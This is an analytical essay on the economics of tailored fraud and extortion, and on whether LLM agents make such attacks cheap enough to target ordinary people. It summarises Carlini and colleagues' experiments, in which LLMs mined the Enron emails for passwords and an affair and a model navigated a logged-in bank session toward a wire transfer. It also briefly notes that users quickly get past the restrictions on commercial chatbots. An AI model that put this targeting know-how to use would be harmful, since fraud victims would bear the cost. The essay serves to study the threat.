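# Does AI remove the labor cost that keeps individualized attacks rare?

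## What individualized attacks are and why most people never face one

An individualized attack is a fraud, break-in or act of extortion that someone prepares for one particular person or organization, using information about them. Most online crime isn't tailored to its victims. In a generic phishing campaign, for example, the attacker writes one message, disguises it as a notice from a bank or parcel service, and sends it to millions of addresses, hoping a few recipients will enter their passwords. The attacker knows nothing about the recipients and does no extra work for each one.

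In August 2024, a group of young men stole over 4,100 bitcoin, worth more than $245 million, from one resident of Washington, D.C. According to prosecutors cited in ABC News' *Man pleads guilty to orchestrating $240 million bitcoin theft from DC resident* (2026), two callers posed as staff of Google and the cryptocurrency exchange Gemini and persuaded the man to give them access to his Google Drive and reveal security codes. The organizer, Malone Lam, pleaded guilty in September 2026.

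The phone call was a small part of the work. *Additional 12 Defendants Charged in RICO Conspiracy*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia, describes a division of labor. Hackers stole or bought databases related to cryptocurrency, and "target identifiers" compared them to find the most valuable people to target. Callers phoned those people, and launderers turned the stolen coins into cash. Burglars went after hardware wallets, small devices that some owners use to store the keys to their cryptocurrency. According to CNA's *Burglar jailed for role in US$250m crypto theft ring*, one member flew to New Mexico in July 2024 and watched a victim's home for several days. He then broke a window with a brick and searched the house for a wallet that the group believed held about $30 million, but did not find it.

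### The stages of an attack

Most individualized attacks pass through five stages, though not always in this order:

1. Choosing a target: finding someone who has something worth taking and whom the attacker can reach.
2. Gaining access or trust: getting into an account or a device, or getting the victim to believe a false identity.
3. Finding leverage: learning what this victim has, fears or will respond to.
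4. Carrying the attack out: making the theft, the threat or the request.
5. Cashing out, where money is the aim: turning access or a victim's payment into money the attacker can keep.

The last stage is easy to overlook because it happens after the victim's money is gone. In the bitcoin case it took several people. One launderer, Kunal Mehta, set up shell companies and charged 10% to convert stolen cryptocurrency into ordinary money, American Banker reported in *Money launderer pleads guilty in $263 million crypto scheme*. He once delivered a duffel bag with about $500,000 in it. Another launderer arranged mansions for the group, whose members were unemployed and often under 20. According to the IRS in *California money launderer sentenced in D.C. to 70 months* (2026), they feared that renting such homes with no legitimate income would attract police attention. An attacker who wants to learn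 a secret or humiliate somebody can stop at stage four.

Account hijacking, a more ordinary crime, gives a better idea of how long the stages take. In *Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion*, Bursztein, Benko and colleagues (2014) studied "manual hijacking" of Google accounts, in which a person rather than a program logs in with a stolen password and looks for a way to make money. The passwords mostly came from phishing, so hijackers got access first, with little effort. They then spent an average of three minutes judging whether an account was worth pursuing, mainly by searching the mailbox for terms such as "wire transfer" and "bank", and dropped those that weren't. They spent another 15 to 20 minutes on promising accounts. Often they used the account to write to the owner's friends, claiming to have been mugged abroad and asking for a loan.

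Bursztein and colleagues briefly followed five hijackers and found that they treated hijacking as a job, starting at about the same time every day, taking a one-hour lunch break together and doing little at weekends. Even a skilled hijacker can fit only so many 20-minute slots into a day.

### Attacks that scale and attacks that do not

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, turned this limit into a definition. Write C(N) for the total cost of attacking N people. An attack is scalable, according to Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, if

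C(2N) ≪ 2 · C(N),

that is, if attacking twice as many people costs much less than twice as much. Attacks of every other kind are non-scalable, and for these

C(N) ∝ N,

so that twice as many targets cost twice as much. Once a phisher has the infrastructure in place, the difference in cost between five million emails and ten million is negligible, as Threatpost noted in *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010), a report on one of Herley's talks. For the burglar in New Mexico, a second house means a second flight and more days of watching.

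Real attacks usually have both a setup cost and some cost per target, and a little algebra shows where the line falls. Suppose C(N) = F + cN, where F is the setup cost and c is the cost of each additional target. The ratio that matters is

C(2N) / 2C(N) = (F + 2cN) / (2F + 2cN).

If the setup cost dominates, the ratio is close to one half, the lowest it can go, since attacking more people never costs less. If the per-target cost dominates, the ratio is close to 1 and the attack is non-scalable. In an invented example, with $1,000 of setup and a thousandth of a cent per target, the ratio is about 0.50 at a million targets. With the same setup and $7 of labor per target, it is 0.94 at a thousand targets. For any c above zero, a large enough N pushes the ratio toward 1. In this sense, "any linear cost component" breaks the first condition, as Herley remarks in the published version, *Security,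 Cybercrime, and Scale*. The algebra is the same whether c is wages, a fee, a burned account or a risk of arrest.

Herley's examples of scalable attacks are familiar: phishing and anything else spread by spam, viruses and worms, and web pages that infect visitors' browsers. His non-scalable examples include spying on a screen or keyboard from close by, because getting near a million people costs far more than getting near one. They also include emails that draw on research about the recipient (spear phishing), guessing a password from the name of the victim's dog, and answering security questions by finding out where the victim went to high school. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) also uses the dog example, arguing that knowing the name may open an occasional bank account, but that finding out the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

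Some crimes start as scalable attacks and become individualized ones. The "Nigerian prince" fraud begins as bulk email, but once somebody answers, a person has to keep up the correspondence and manipulate the victim, so the labor grows with the number of people who reply.

### How many people can have a personal attacker

Security engineers traditionally reason about one defender and one determined attacker, who tries every method until something works. Herley objects that there are too few attackers for each user to face a persistent one of their own. When he wrote, about two billion people used the internet. If two million people were attacking them, cybercriminals would be about a third as common as software developers, and users would still outnumber attackers 1,000 to one.

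Even at that ratio, attackers could in principle spend an hour or two on every person each year, since one attacker working forty-hour weeks could give an hour to each of 1,000 people in 25 weeks. This does not happen because an attack must, on average, bring in more than it costs, and an hour spent on a randomly chosen person usually will not.

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) gives an example that shows how badly an hour of work per target compares with bulk email. One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. If the spammer merely broke even, the campaign also cost $2,800. For the same money, an attacker who spends an hour of minimum-wage work on each target reaches 386 people, or roughly one for every 900,000 that the spammer reaches. Such an attacker has to find the few people worth far more than average and ignore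 the rest. The paper's abstract therefore concludes that "most users never experience most attacks", including the many users who neglect basic precautions.

Measurements mostly fit this picture. Bursztein and colleagues counted an average of nine manual hijackings per million active Google users per day in 2012 and 2013, including those that Google stopped partway. They call this exceedingly rare, but over a year it comes to about 3,300 per million, or one user in 300. That is uncommon, but not exceedingly rare, for an attack that takes under half an hour.

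Attacks that take weeks are much rarer. For *Hack for Hire*, researchers working with Google posed as customers and ordered break-ins to email accounts they had set up for invented people, each with a small business and a Facebook page. Of the 27 services they contacted, five made a real attempt. These five sent an average of ten messages over 25 days, posing as Google, a bank, a government office or an acquaintance, and some changed their approach when a login code stopped them. The going price was $100 to $400. Google used traces left by the successful services to identify 372 targeted accounts in seven months of 2018, about one in every million users. Off-the-shelf phishing kits, by comparison, affected more than 12 million users a year.

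The gap between one in 300 and one in a million supports only limited conclusions. The one-in-a-million figure is a lower bound because it leaves out people who never took the bait and covers only services that shared one login tool. It also reflects how few customers want a particular person's email. A few hundred dollars is not a prohibitive price for an attack on somebody rich, so labor cost can hardly explain such a small market by itself.

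### Software that does the work

The 1,000-to-one ratio counts people, whose role is to supply hours of work. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that reads and writes text. An LLM agent is an LLM running inside a program that gives it a goal and tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. The model writes the next step, the program executes it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the agent finishes the task or stops without finishing it. Most agents do ordinary office work. In a December 2024 survey of 67 deployed agents, reproduced in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most specialized in operating computers or in software engineering.

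Agents can substitute for human labor because the middle stages of an attack consist largely of reading, judging and writing. Conventional programs were bad at this because every mailbox and victim is different, so a person had to do it. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) ran LLMs over half a million emails from the energy company Enron. Without human help, a model found highly sensitive personal information, including an executive's affair with another employee. The hijackers of Google accounts, who spent only three minutes searching a mailbox, would probably have missed it.

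An operator can also run many copies of an agent at once. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey of the field, describes agents that find and exploit software weaknesses in parallel, without direct supervision, and for less than human attackers would cost. Agents cannot replace people for physical tasks, such as breaking a window or handing over a duffel bag.

The effect of cheaper labor depends on what was limiting attackers. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) describes an attacker who wants money, has the technical skill, and is "constrained primarily by human labor". AI agents would loosen that constraint immediately. But the paper assumes the constraint as part of its threat model and does not measure it. People who disagree about the future of individualized attacks disagree mostly about whether that assumption is true.

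### The two positions

Carlini and colleagues argue that attackers today can either put great effort into one valuable target or use the same crude method against millions, but almost never both, because tailoring an attack takes human effort. They argue that if LLMs supply that effort cheaply, attackers can tailor attacks to millions of people, and ordinary people become worth targeting individually. An earlier report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, also expected AI to ease the trade-off between the scale of attacks and their efficacy.

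On the opposing view, labor is only one of the constraints on attacking each target. Attackers also need accounts, a way to receive money, and banks, platforms and launderers to pass it through, and every further target is another chance of detection. Cheaper conversation does not reduce these needs or the risk of detection. Before LLM agents existed, Herley argued that stealing bank passwords was already easy and that attackers were short of money mules, the people whose accounts receive stolen money and pass it on.

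## How the cost per target decides who is worth attacking

Both sides accept that attackers weigh the likely return from a target against the cost of attacking it, but they disagree about how far AI lowers that cost. In a small model with fairly ordinary assumptions, making attacks ten times cheaper makes far more than ten times as many people worth attacking.

### The value threshold

Take one potential target. Let v be the person's wealth, s the chance that the attack succeeds, f the share of the wealth that the attacker gets if it does, and c the per-target cost. The attack pays on average if

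s × f × v > c.

Dividing both sides by s × f gives the least a target must be worth, the value threshold:

v* = c / (s × f).

If one attack in 100 succeeds and the attacker then gets half the victim's savings, the average attack brings in 0.5% of the target's savings. An attack is therefore profitable only if the target's savings are more than 200 times its cost, so a $200 attack makes sense only against people with more than $40,000 in savings.

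The attacker pays c for every attempt, including failures, so if a fraction s of attempts succeed, each success costs c/s on average. Software that cuts the cost per attempt to a tenth but also cuts the success rate to a tenth doesn't change how much a successful attack must yield to break even.

Large sums have always justified a lot of labor. In the Complex Systems podcast episode *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*, Goregaokar, a software engineer, recalls that callers persuaded a wealthy woman to hand a courier $50,000 in a shoebox. He presumes that people did all the work by phone. A $50,000 payoff could cover many hours of calls, including failed attempts on other people.

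### Value is concentrated in few people

In the 2010 paper that compared an hour of work per target with bulk email, Herley asks what the more laborious attacker would need in order to keep up. An attacker's revenue is the number of people reached (N), times the fraction who fall for the attack (Y), times the average amount taken from each victim (V). If a targeted attacker and a bulk attacker spend the same sum, the targeted one earns at least as much only if

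Y(targeted) / Y(bulk) ≥ [N(bulk) / N(targeted)] × [V(bulk) / V(targeted)].

If a bulk attacker reaches 10,000 times as many people, a targeted attacker who takes 1,000 times as much from each victim needs a success rate ten times as high to earn as much. A targeted attacker who takes the same amount from each victim needs a success rate 10,000 times as high, which personal detail does not achieve. In an experiment that Herley cites, 16% of people fell for a generic phishing email and 72% fell for one that used information about them, 4.5 times as many. For the same reason, adding personal detail to bulk email hardly ever paid. The spam campaign in Herley's example made less than a thousandth of a cent per message, so even if personalization had multiplied its success rate by 4.5, it would have been worthwhile only if it cost no more than two or three thousandths of a cent per message.

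The targeted attacker therefore depends on richer victims. This works only if a few people hold most of the value and an outsider can tell who they are. Herley thinks the first condition usually holds, because wealth and fame are very unequally distributed. He says that fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth. The second condition is harder to meet, because an outsider usually can't tell whether a given computer holds anything worth stealing, as Threatpost noted in its report of Herley's talk, and finding out takes time.

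Matching a bulk attacker's revenue is a stricter test than making a profit. To profit, a targeted attacker only has to earn more than the attack costs, including what the same hours could have earned elsewhere. Spammers earn so little that giving up bulk email probably adds little to that cost. Even under this looser test, most people are safe from targeted attacks if the threshold is $40,000 and they have much less than that.

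### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A million people each have at least $1,000 in savings, and the savings follow a power law, a distribution in which a few people have very large amounts. The number of people with more than v dollars is

1,000,000 × (1,000 / v)^1.5.

As before, 1% of attacks succeed and the attacker takes half the target's savings. At $200 per target, the attacker breaks even on someone with $40,000 in savings, and about 3,950 people, or 0.4% of the population, have more than that. At $20 per target, the break-even point falls to $4,000, and 125,000 people, or one in eight, are above it. Cutting the cost to a tenth therefore multiplies the number of people worth attacking by 10^1.5, or about 32.

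The 1.5 in the formula is the exponent of the power law, and the result depends heavily on it. A low exponent means that more of the money belongs to very rich people. In general, a tenfold fall in cost multiplies the pool by 10 raised to the exponent:

| Exponent | People worth attacking at $200 | People worth attacking at $20 | Growth of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 17,300 | 218,000 | 13 times |
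| 1.5 | 3,950 | 125,000 | 32 times |
| 2 | 625 | 62,500 | 100 times |
| 3 | 16 | 15,600 | 1,000 times |

The pool of people worth attacking grows most slowly where wealth is most concentrated, because more people are already above the high threshold. With an exponent of 1.5, 19% of people have more than the average wealth. Herley's figure of 2% requires an exponent barely above 1, and in a population that unequal, a tenfold fall in cost would multiply the pool by little more than ten. Growth stops when the cost falls to $5 per target, because the threshold is then $1,000 and everyone is worth attacking.

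As the cost per target falls, profit grows much more slowly than the number of people worth attacking. With an exponent of 1.5, the people above any threshold have on average three times the threshold. At $200 per target, the attacker makes 3,950 attacks, finds about 40 victims, takes an average of $60,000 from each, and clears about $1.6 million after costs. At $20, the attacker makes 125,000 attacks, finds 1,250 victims, takes an average of $6,000 from each, and clears $5 million. The lower cost produces 32 times as many victims but only about three times as much stolen money and profit. If this is roughly right, cheaper labor would spread individualized attacks to people of modest means without making attackers enormously richer.

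If labor made up $180 of the original $200 cost per target, and fees, accounts and risk made up the rest, an attack would still cost $20 per target with free labor.

The threshold also leaves out setup costs. In a toy model by Carlini and colleagues, the value of attacking a software weakness equals the profit per affected user times the number of affected users, minus the cost of finding the weakness and writing code to exploit it. Attacking software with only a handful of users may not recover that cost, even if each user is well above the threshold. Carlini and colleagues use this to explain why attackers rarely target little-used software.

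### The cost of wrong guesses

In the worked example the attacker could see everyone's savings. But rich people are not necessarily good targets, as Herley points out in the 2012 paper *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* The world's richest people are easy to identify, but attacking them is not a reliable way to make money. A viable target is someone who would fall for the attack and lose more to the attacker than the attack costs. The same person must have money, believe the story, and have a bank that lets the money go in a way it can't reverse. The attacker finds out only by trying, and spends as much on the people who turn out not to be viable as on those who are.

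Let d be the fraction of the population that is viable, C the cost of an attack, and G the net gain from a successful one. Attacking everybody pays only if

d > C / (G + C).

If 1% of people are viable targets, a success must bring in 99 times the cost of an attack for attacking everyone to break even. Otherwise, the attacker has to choose targets using signs such as a person's address, job or employer.

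*Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* works out how good these signs must be. When viable people are rare, Bayes' theorem gives, approximately,

P(viable, given the signs) ≈ d × P(signs, if viable) / P(signs, if not viable).

If a fraction d of people are viable targets and the attacker needs at least a fraction T of attacks to succeed, the signs used to choose targets must be about T/d times as common among viable people as among the rest. If 1 person in 10,000 is viable and 1 attack in 20 must succeed, T/d is (1/20) / (1/10,000) = 500.

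For instance, a sign that half of all viable targets show must appear in at most one in 1,000 other people. Few signs are that good, even in fields with decades of data. According to the same article, a positive mammogram is about 14.5 times more common among women with cancer than among women without it. For the decision to remove an appendix, the equivalent ratio is about 8.

If the cost of an attack falls a hundredfold while the gain stays the same, an attacker who needed one success in 20 now needs only one in 2,000, and the required factor drops from 500 to 5. The attacker, who previously needed a test far better than a mammogram, can now use one that is worse, such as a sign shown by half of viable people and a tenth of everybody else.

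Herley's 2012 paper makes it possible to estimate how many more people this exposes. The attacker gives everyone a score, and the scores of viable and non-viable people form two overlapping bell curves. The most profitable policy is to keep lowering the bar until the next group of people only just breaks even, which happens where their scores are

[(1 − d) / d] × (C / G)

times more common among viable people than among the rest. In one of his cases, a viable person outscores a non-viable one 95% of the time, a success brings in 20 times the cost, and 1 person in 10,000 is viable. The best policy then attacks only 6.5% of the viable people. The other 93.5% would have fallen for it, but the attacker can't find them without wasting too many attempts on others.

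If the attack becomes ten times cheaper and nothing else changes, the share of viable people who are attacked rises from 6.5% to 30%. If it becomes a hundred times cheaper, the share rises to 68%. In a population of a million with 100 viable people, that hundredfold reduction takes the attacker from six or seven victims and about 60 wasted attacks to 68 victims and about 32,000 wasted attacks. The number of victims rises tenfold, while the number of people who face a personal attack rises more than 400-fold. Most of them lose nothing, though they have to deal with the attempt, so a count of attempts would greatly exaggerate the growth in harm.

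Cheap attempts also remove the risk of running out of money before the first success, which Herley considers serious. An attacker who starts with $10,000, spends $20 per attempt and succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 60% chance of going broke without finding a victim. Herley therefore expects attackers to be more cautious than the formula implies and to leave even more of the viable targets alone. At 20 cents per attempt, $10,000 pays for 50,000 attempts, and the chance of finding no victim is almost zero.

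Attackers also learn which signs matter by studying past victims, so they have little to learn from when victims are rare. Herley calls this a Catch-22 because attackers need a good selection method to find victims and many victims to develop one. He estimates that a very accurate method might take hundreds of examples. If 1 person in 10,000 is viable, finding 300 of them by attacking at random takes about three million attacks. That costs $60 million at $20 per attack and $600,000 at 20 cents. An attacker can at least consider spending the smaller amount, but one who starts with no idea whom to choose may still lose money for a long time.

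People also differ in what they would fall for, and this protects them. Herley imagines splitting one group of potential victims into 20, each susceptible to a different attack. In his example, the attacker reaches 34% of the viable people when one attack works on all of them, but under 2% after the split, though just as many people are vulnerable. In the formula, dividing d by 20 makes the required signs about 20 times stronger, and dividing C by 20 returns them to their original strength. If C falls that far and preparing 20 different attacks also costs little, variety among victims no longer protects them much.

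All these calculations assume that researching a target costs little compared with attacking them. The hijackers of Google accounts worked this way, taking a quick first look at each mailbox. If software makes attacks nearly free, researching targets could become the larger expense, and attacking people may then be cheaper than finding out whether they are worth attacking.

### Why fraudsters say they are from Nigeria

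Herley's 2012 paper examines why scammers who email people promising a share of a hidden fortune so often mention Nigeria, even though many readers associate the country with exactly this fraud. On a website that collects such emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money, and another 34% named some other country in West Africa. Since the senders are making up the story anyway, they could just as easily claim to be writing from Portugal.

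Herley argues that the fraudster wants most people to ignore the email, because the labor starts only when somebody replies. The worst outcome for the fraudster is a correspondent who plays along for a long time and then becomes suspicious when asked for money. An absurd opening repels such people. Few people still answer, but those who do are unusually likely to pay.

An invented example shows how this choice depends on the cost of labor. An implausible email brings 100 replies, and 10 of those people eventually pay. A plausible one, sent to the same addresses, brings 2,000 replies, and 20 pay. Each payment is $1,900. The profits are:

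| Cost of each conversation | Implausible email | Plausible email |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $17,000 | −$2,000 |
| $0.20 | $18,980 | $37,600 |

The plausible email brings in an extra $19,000 but requires 1,900 extra conversations, so it is the better choice when a conversation costs less than $10. A fraudster gains from making the opening more believable as long as the extra payers bring in more than the extra conversations cost. Cheaper labor therefore favors openings that fool more people, including those who would have dismissed the Nigerian prince email.

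In *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, the security writers Schneier and Raghavan (2023) drew this conclusion soon after chatbots became popular. They argued that the limit on fraud was the work of persuading people to pay, never the number who answered the first email, and that language models could do this work in thousands of conversations at once. Their conclusion holds if Herley's account is right and the models are persuasive enough, but they offered no measurements of either.

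The linguist Deborah Schaffer, who has studied the language of these emails, only partly accepts Herley's explanation. In Dark Reading's *Will Generative AI Kill the Nigerian Prince Scam?*, she suggests that many of the senders are doing their best and simply don't write English well. This plausibly explains the bad grammar, but not why the senders mention Nigeria, since someone who writes poor English could still claim to be from another country. Herley's evidence also has a weakness, because a website that collects fraudulent emails contains the ones that people recognized, so it probably has too many absurd emails and too few subtle ones.

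If Schaffer is right, AI helps the sender even if it only corrects the first email. If Herley is right, better first emails are a drawback for the sender until handling the replies also costs less.

There is little doubt that fraud often combines a cheap opening with expensive follow-up. *Victim as a Service* (2025), a paper on engaging with scammers, describes this arrangement in fake technical support and account recovery. Automated messages create urgency, and on-call staff take over when somebody responds. Some operations have more than one tier of staff.

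Defenders can exploit this arrangement too. Scam-baiters answer fraudulent emails for sport and keep the sender busy for as long as possible. Herley recommends doing this deliberately, since every false prospect makes real ones harder to find. But the tactic hurts fraudsters only as much as their time is worth. If nine fake replies accompanied each of the 100 replies to the implausible email, the sender would lose $18,000 at $20 per conversation, which would wipe out the profit, but only $180 at 20 cents per conversation.

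### Attackers who want the same victims

The analysis so far assumes a single attacker, so nobody else can have emptied an account first. In *Small World*, a 2013 paper, Herley considers several attackers who look for victims in the same population. They go after some of the same victims, and together they always extract less than one of them would alone. The problem gets worse as victims get rarer.

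How much rival attackers reduce each other's share of victims depends on what a 1% success rate means. If one person in 100 would fall for any competent attacker and the other 99 for none, ten attackers who approach the same 100 people have one victim to share. If instead everyone has a 1% chance of slipping up each time, the ten attackers find nearly ten victims and barely affect each other. Herley's 2012 model assumes the first case, treating viability as a fixed trait. The truth is probably in between, since some people are more trusting than others but anyone can make a mistake.

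Even in the first case, competition doesn't necessarily protect anyone. In the worked example at $20 per target, a person with $40,000 is worth $200 to an attacker on average, so ten attackers can pursue that person before the average return to each drops to $20. A person with $4,000 supports one attacker. If new attackers keep arriving as long as there is money to be made, they will target richer people until attacking them is no more profitable than attacking people with $4,000. The $5 million profit disappears, but the same 125,000 people still face attacks, many of them from several attackers.

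Over a longer period, attackers can also use up the supply of victims. *A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) compares phishing to fishing in open waters. No phisher can keep the others out, and every dollar one steals is gone for the rest. A victim may also become more careful with whatever money is left. As total effort rises, the total stolen rises to a peak and then falls as the supply runs down. People keep taking up phishing until an hour of it earns no more than an hour of the best other work available to them. The paper concludes that making phishing easier leads to more phishing but less money stolen, because it draws in effort well beyond the peak.

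This would be reassuring if it applied to individualized attacks, but whether it does depends on which side of the peak the attackers start from. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attackers together put in E thousand hours a year and earn 100 − E dollars per hour. The total they steal is E × (100 − E) thousand dollars, which peaks at 50,000 hours. If an hour costs $80, they stop at 20,000 hours and steal $1.6 million. If it costs $40, they stop at 60,000 hours and steal $2.4 million. If it costs $10, they stop at 90,000 hours and steal $0.9 million, less than at the start. When attacks are expensive, making them cheaper increases total losses until the cost has fallen a long way.

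Herley and Florêncio acknowledge that this can happen if costs are high or something keeps newcomers out, but they consider it unlikely for phishing. They cite a survey in which 66% of people had received phishing emails, so phishers had no large new population left to find. They also expect any early profits to be brief, as in the Klondike gold rush. More than 100,000 people set out within six months of the news reaching Seattle in July 1897, and the gold was mostly gone by the summer of 1899.

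Their estimate of the money at stake was correspondingly low, at $61 million a year in the United States, about a fiftieth of a widely quoted figure. They multiplied the number of victims by the median reported loss of $200 instead of the mean of $886, because they distrusted the largest claims. That is reasonable for bulk phishing, where losses are small and a few exaggerated answers can distort a survey. It would work poorly for individualized attacks, where a few large losses can make up much of the total, and in the worked example it would miss nearly half the money.

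The argument from the survey leads to the opposite conclusion for individualized attacks, at least at first. Almost everyone has received a phishing email, but if Herley is right, almost nobody has had an attacker study them personally, which leaves a very large population that such attackers have not yet tried. Cheaper individualized attacks would therefore first lead to more victims and more stolen money. Any decline from overcrowding would come only after attackers had worked through a good part of that population.

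## The argument that AI makes individualized attacks cheap at scale

If the cost per target falls far enough, many people who are safe today become worth attacking. Several researchers and security writers argue that AI is bringing about such a fall. They rarely spell out every step, but the argument needs five premises:

1. Individualized attacks are rare because they take skilled attention, which is scarce.
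2. AI supplies that attention cheaply.
3. The AI's work is good enough for attacks to keep succeeding at something like the old rate.
4. What the attacker still has to pay for each target is less than the expected gain.
5. Attackers will adopt the technology.

The value threshold shows how the first four fit together. Split the per-target cost into labor, L, and everything else, K. The least a target must be worth is then

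v* = (L + K) / (s × f),

with s the chance of success and f the share of the target's wealth taken, as before. The argument says that L is most of the cost today, that AI takes it close to zero, that s holds up, and that K is small.

Once labor is cheap, the share of people worth attacking depends heavily on K, the non-labor cost of each attack. Suppose again that one attack in 100 succeeds and takes half the victim's savings. If labor falls from $180 to $1 and K is $20, the break-even threshold for a victim's savings drops from $40,000 to $4,200, and about 12% of the invented population of savers have more than that. If K is $100, the same fall in labor leaves the threshold at $20,200, and only about 1% have more.

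Proponents of the argument accept that every target still has obstacles. The victim has to believe the story, the email account may require a login code, and the bank may query the payment. They claim only that AI makes each obstacle cheap to get past. In one experiment, Carlini and colleagues gave an LLM control of a logged-in session at an international bank and instructed it to wire $500. The model navigated the menus and forms with 11 clicks and 7 text entries, for about $3 of computing. A thief could not have completed the transfer this way, because the bank requires a second confirmation before it wires money to a new recipient. Proponents would answer that the thief now has to talk the customer into confirming, and that LLMs are good at conversation. Skeptics would answer that the customer may call the bank instead.

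### From forecast to experiment

Most of this argument appears in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which 26 researchers published in February 2018. They call an AI system efficient if it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and scalable if more computing power or more copies let it do the task many more times. Their main example is spear phishing, in which the attacker has to pick valuable targets, research their social and professional networks, and write messages tailored to them. Automating some of this work would let more people carry out such attacks, let existing attackers carry out more of them, and make more targets worth attacking. It might also let attackers target people whose language they don't speak.

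In 2018 this was a forecast. The researchers knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, and relied on demonstrations such as a system from the security company ZeroFox, which wrote tweets tailored to each recipient's interests and got many people to click a link. They also had little evidence for the first premise. They cited a survey in which 82% of decision-makers reported a shortage of security skills, but the respondents worked for legitimate organizations, so the survey didn't measure how hard it is for criminals to hire.

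In 2023, Schneier and Raghavan shifted attention from the first message to the weeks or months of conversation that follow it in a long-running investment fraud. They also explained why AI companies could not stop such fraud by refusing to help. Compact models already ran on good laptops, and users got around the restrictions on the big commercial models within minutes of each release. Data brokers sold the personal details needed to tailor an approach. But they overstated the first premise by saying that only nation-states could once carry out targeted attacks on individuals. Years before chatbots became popular, the hack-for-hire services that researchers tested would go after a chosen person's email for a few hundred dollars.

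The 2025 paper by Carlini and colleagues states the argument most carefully and reports its first substantial tests. It describes attackers today as choosing between depth, which means one valuable target, and breadth, which means millions of ordinary ones. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key, is a typical breadth attack. It works because nearly everyone wants their files back, but it is a crude way to make money from any one person. Some victims have backups or keep everything in the cloud, and many would pay more to keep a secret than to recover their files. Finding that secret used to take a person, and no attacker could afford to have someone search every infected computer.

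The researchers compared an LLM with older software on 1,000 documents, half of which contained a password. A conventional search tool found about 330 of the passwords in English but only 21 in Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin translations, because somebody would have to write new rules for each language. The number the LLM found varied by no more than 6% across ten languages.

Carlini and colleagues don't expect LLMs to help the most capable attackers much, because governments already have all the staff they need and the models of early 2025 were worse than human experts at breaking into well-defended systems. The second reason has since weakened. According to the abstract of a talk by Nicholas Carlini, which the website Futurist reproduces in *Insights · April 1st, 2026* (2026), recent models find unknown flaws in large software projects that people have tested for decades. But the argument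 about ordinary people doesn't depend on expert skill, since it requires only an attacker who is competent, very cheap and available in any number.

The latest version of the argument extends it to attacks that take months. On the podcast Complex Systems, Manish Goregaokar describes an imagined fraud against a programmer who goes through several rounds of interviews with a plausible company. While filling out the paperwork, the programmer enters an email password on a fake login page. The programmer doesn't get the job, and the attacker reads the programmer's mail for months, waiting for the best moment to strike. Goregaokar points out that a person could do all of this without an LLM, but the labor would cost too much to be worthwhile against most victims.

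The host, Patrick McKenzie, who writes about finance, adds that thieves usually use or sell stolen credentials quickly because they soon stop working. A thief who could afford to keep reading a victim's messages might predict when the victim was going to sell a house. If that attention became cheap, thieves would gain more from a target as well as spend less on the attack.

McKenzie says that in early 2026, looking like a rich technology professional was enough to attract an individualized attack, and that a fake Bloomberg reporter had recently tried one on him. He expects that within six to 12 months, anyone who can buy a $500 gift card will be worth attacking this way. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, a $500 gain justifies spending at most $5 per attempt, including fees and burned accounts. McKenzie does not estimate these costs, and his forecast period runs into 2027.

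### What it costs to read a mailbox

Carlini and colleagues measured what it costs to have LLMs read people's emails closely, using the half a million Enron emails from the mailboxes of 150 employees. The easier task was to find passwords, and for this they compared cheap LLMs with a conventional tool that companies use to stop sensitive data from leaking. For the harder task, working out something about a person's life, they gave a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all the emails of one employee at a time and asked it to describe everyone that employee was writing to. In one mailbox, it identified one correspondent as the employee's wife from messages about groceries and errands, and a coworker as his lover from flirtatious emails and plans to meet.

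| Task | Tool | Result | Total cost | Cost per mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords | Conventional tool | About 300 found, precision just under 70% | $1.50 | 1 cent |
| Passwords | Cheap LLM | Over 600 found, precision over 95% | $60 to $100 | 40 to 67 cents |
| Relationships | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | One affair found | Several thousand dollars | About $20, if the total was $3,000 |

Precision is the share of reported passwords that were actually passwords. The LLM found twice as many passwords and was wrong far less often, but it cost at least 40 times as much. By the paper's estimate, the extra cost pays off if a password is worth more than 40 cents to the attacker.

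The second task is closer to what an individualized attack needs, and the model's saving on it was modest. An average mailbox held about 3,300 emails, so a person who spent ten seconds on each would need about nine hours, which costs about $67 at the US federal minimum wage. The model did the job for perhaps a third of that, and a human reader in a poor country might have been cheaper than the model. Carlini and colleagues say that all their attacks were probably still too expensive to be profitable, so their argument depends on prices continuing to fall.

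Prices have fallen quickly, though estimates of the speed vary widely. The paper cites the research group Epoch AI as finding that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 over three years. That seems to be a misreading that weakens the paper's own case, since *The Price of Progress* (2025) describes the same analysis as finding a fall by a factor of 10 to 1,000 per year. *The Price of Progress* also cites a study in which the cost of solving problems fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one mathematics test and 3.23 a year on another. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* puts the drop in price at more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, or a factor of at least 3.2 a year.

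These rates give a rough price for late 2026, about 18 months after the paper appeared. The price of reading a mailbox as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did would have fallen from $20 to about $3.50 at 3.2 times a year, or to about 60 cents at ten times a year. The password test offers a precedent for the lower figure, because GPT-4o mini, one of the cheap models, found passwords more accurately than the original GPT-4 at less than a hundredth of the price. If a cheap model can now do what only Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do then, reading a mailbox costs roughly what the password search did, around 50 cents. The trends come mostly from exam-style questions, so any figure between 50 cents and a few dollars is plausible.

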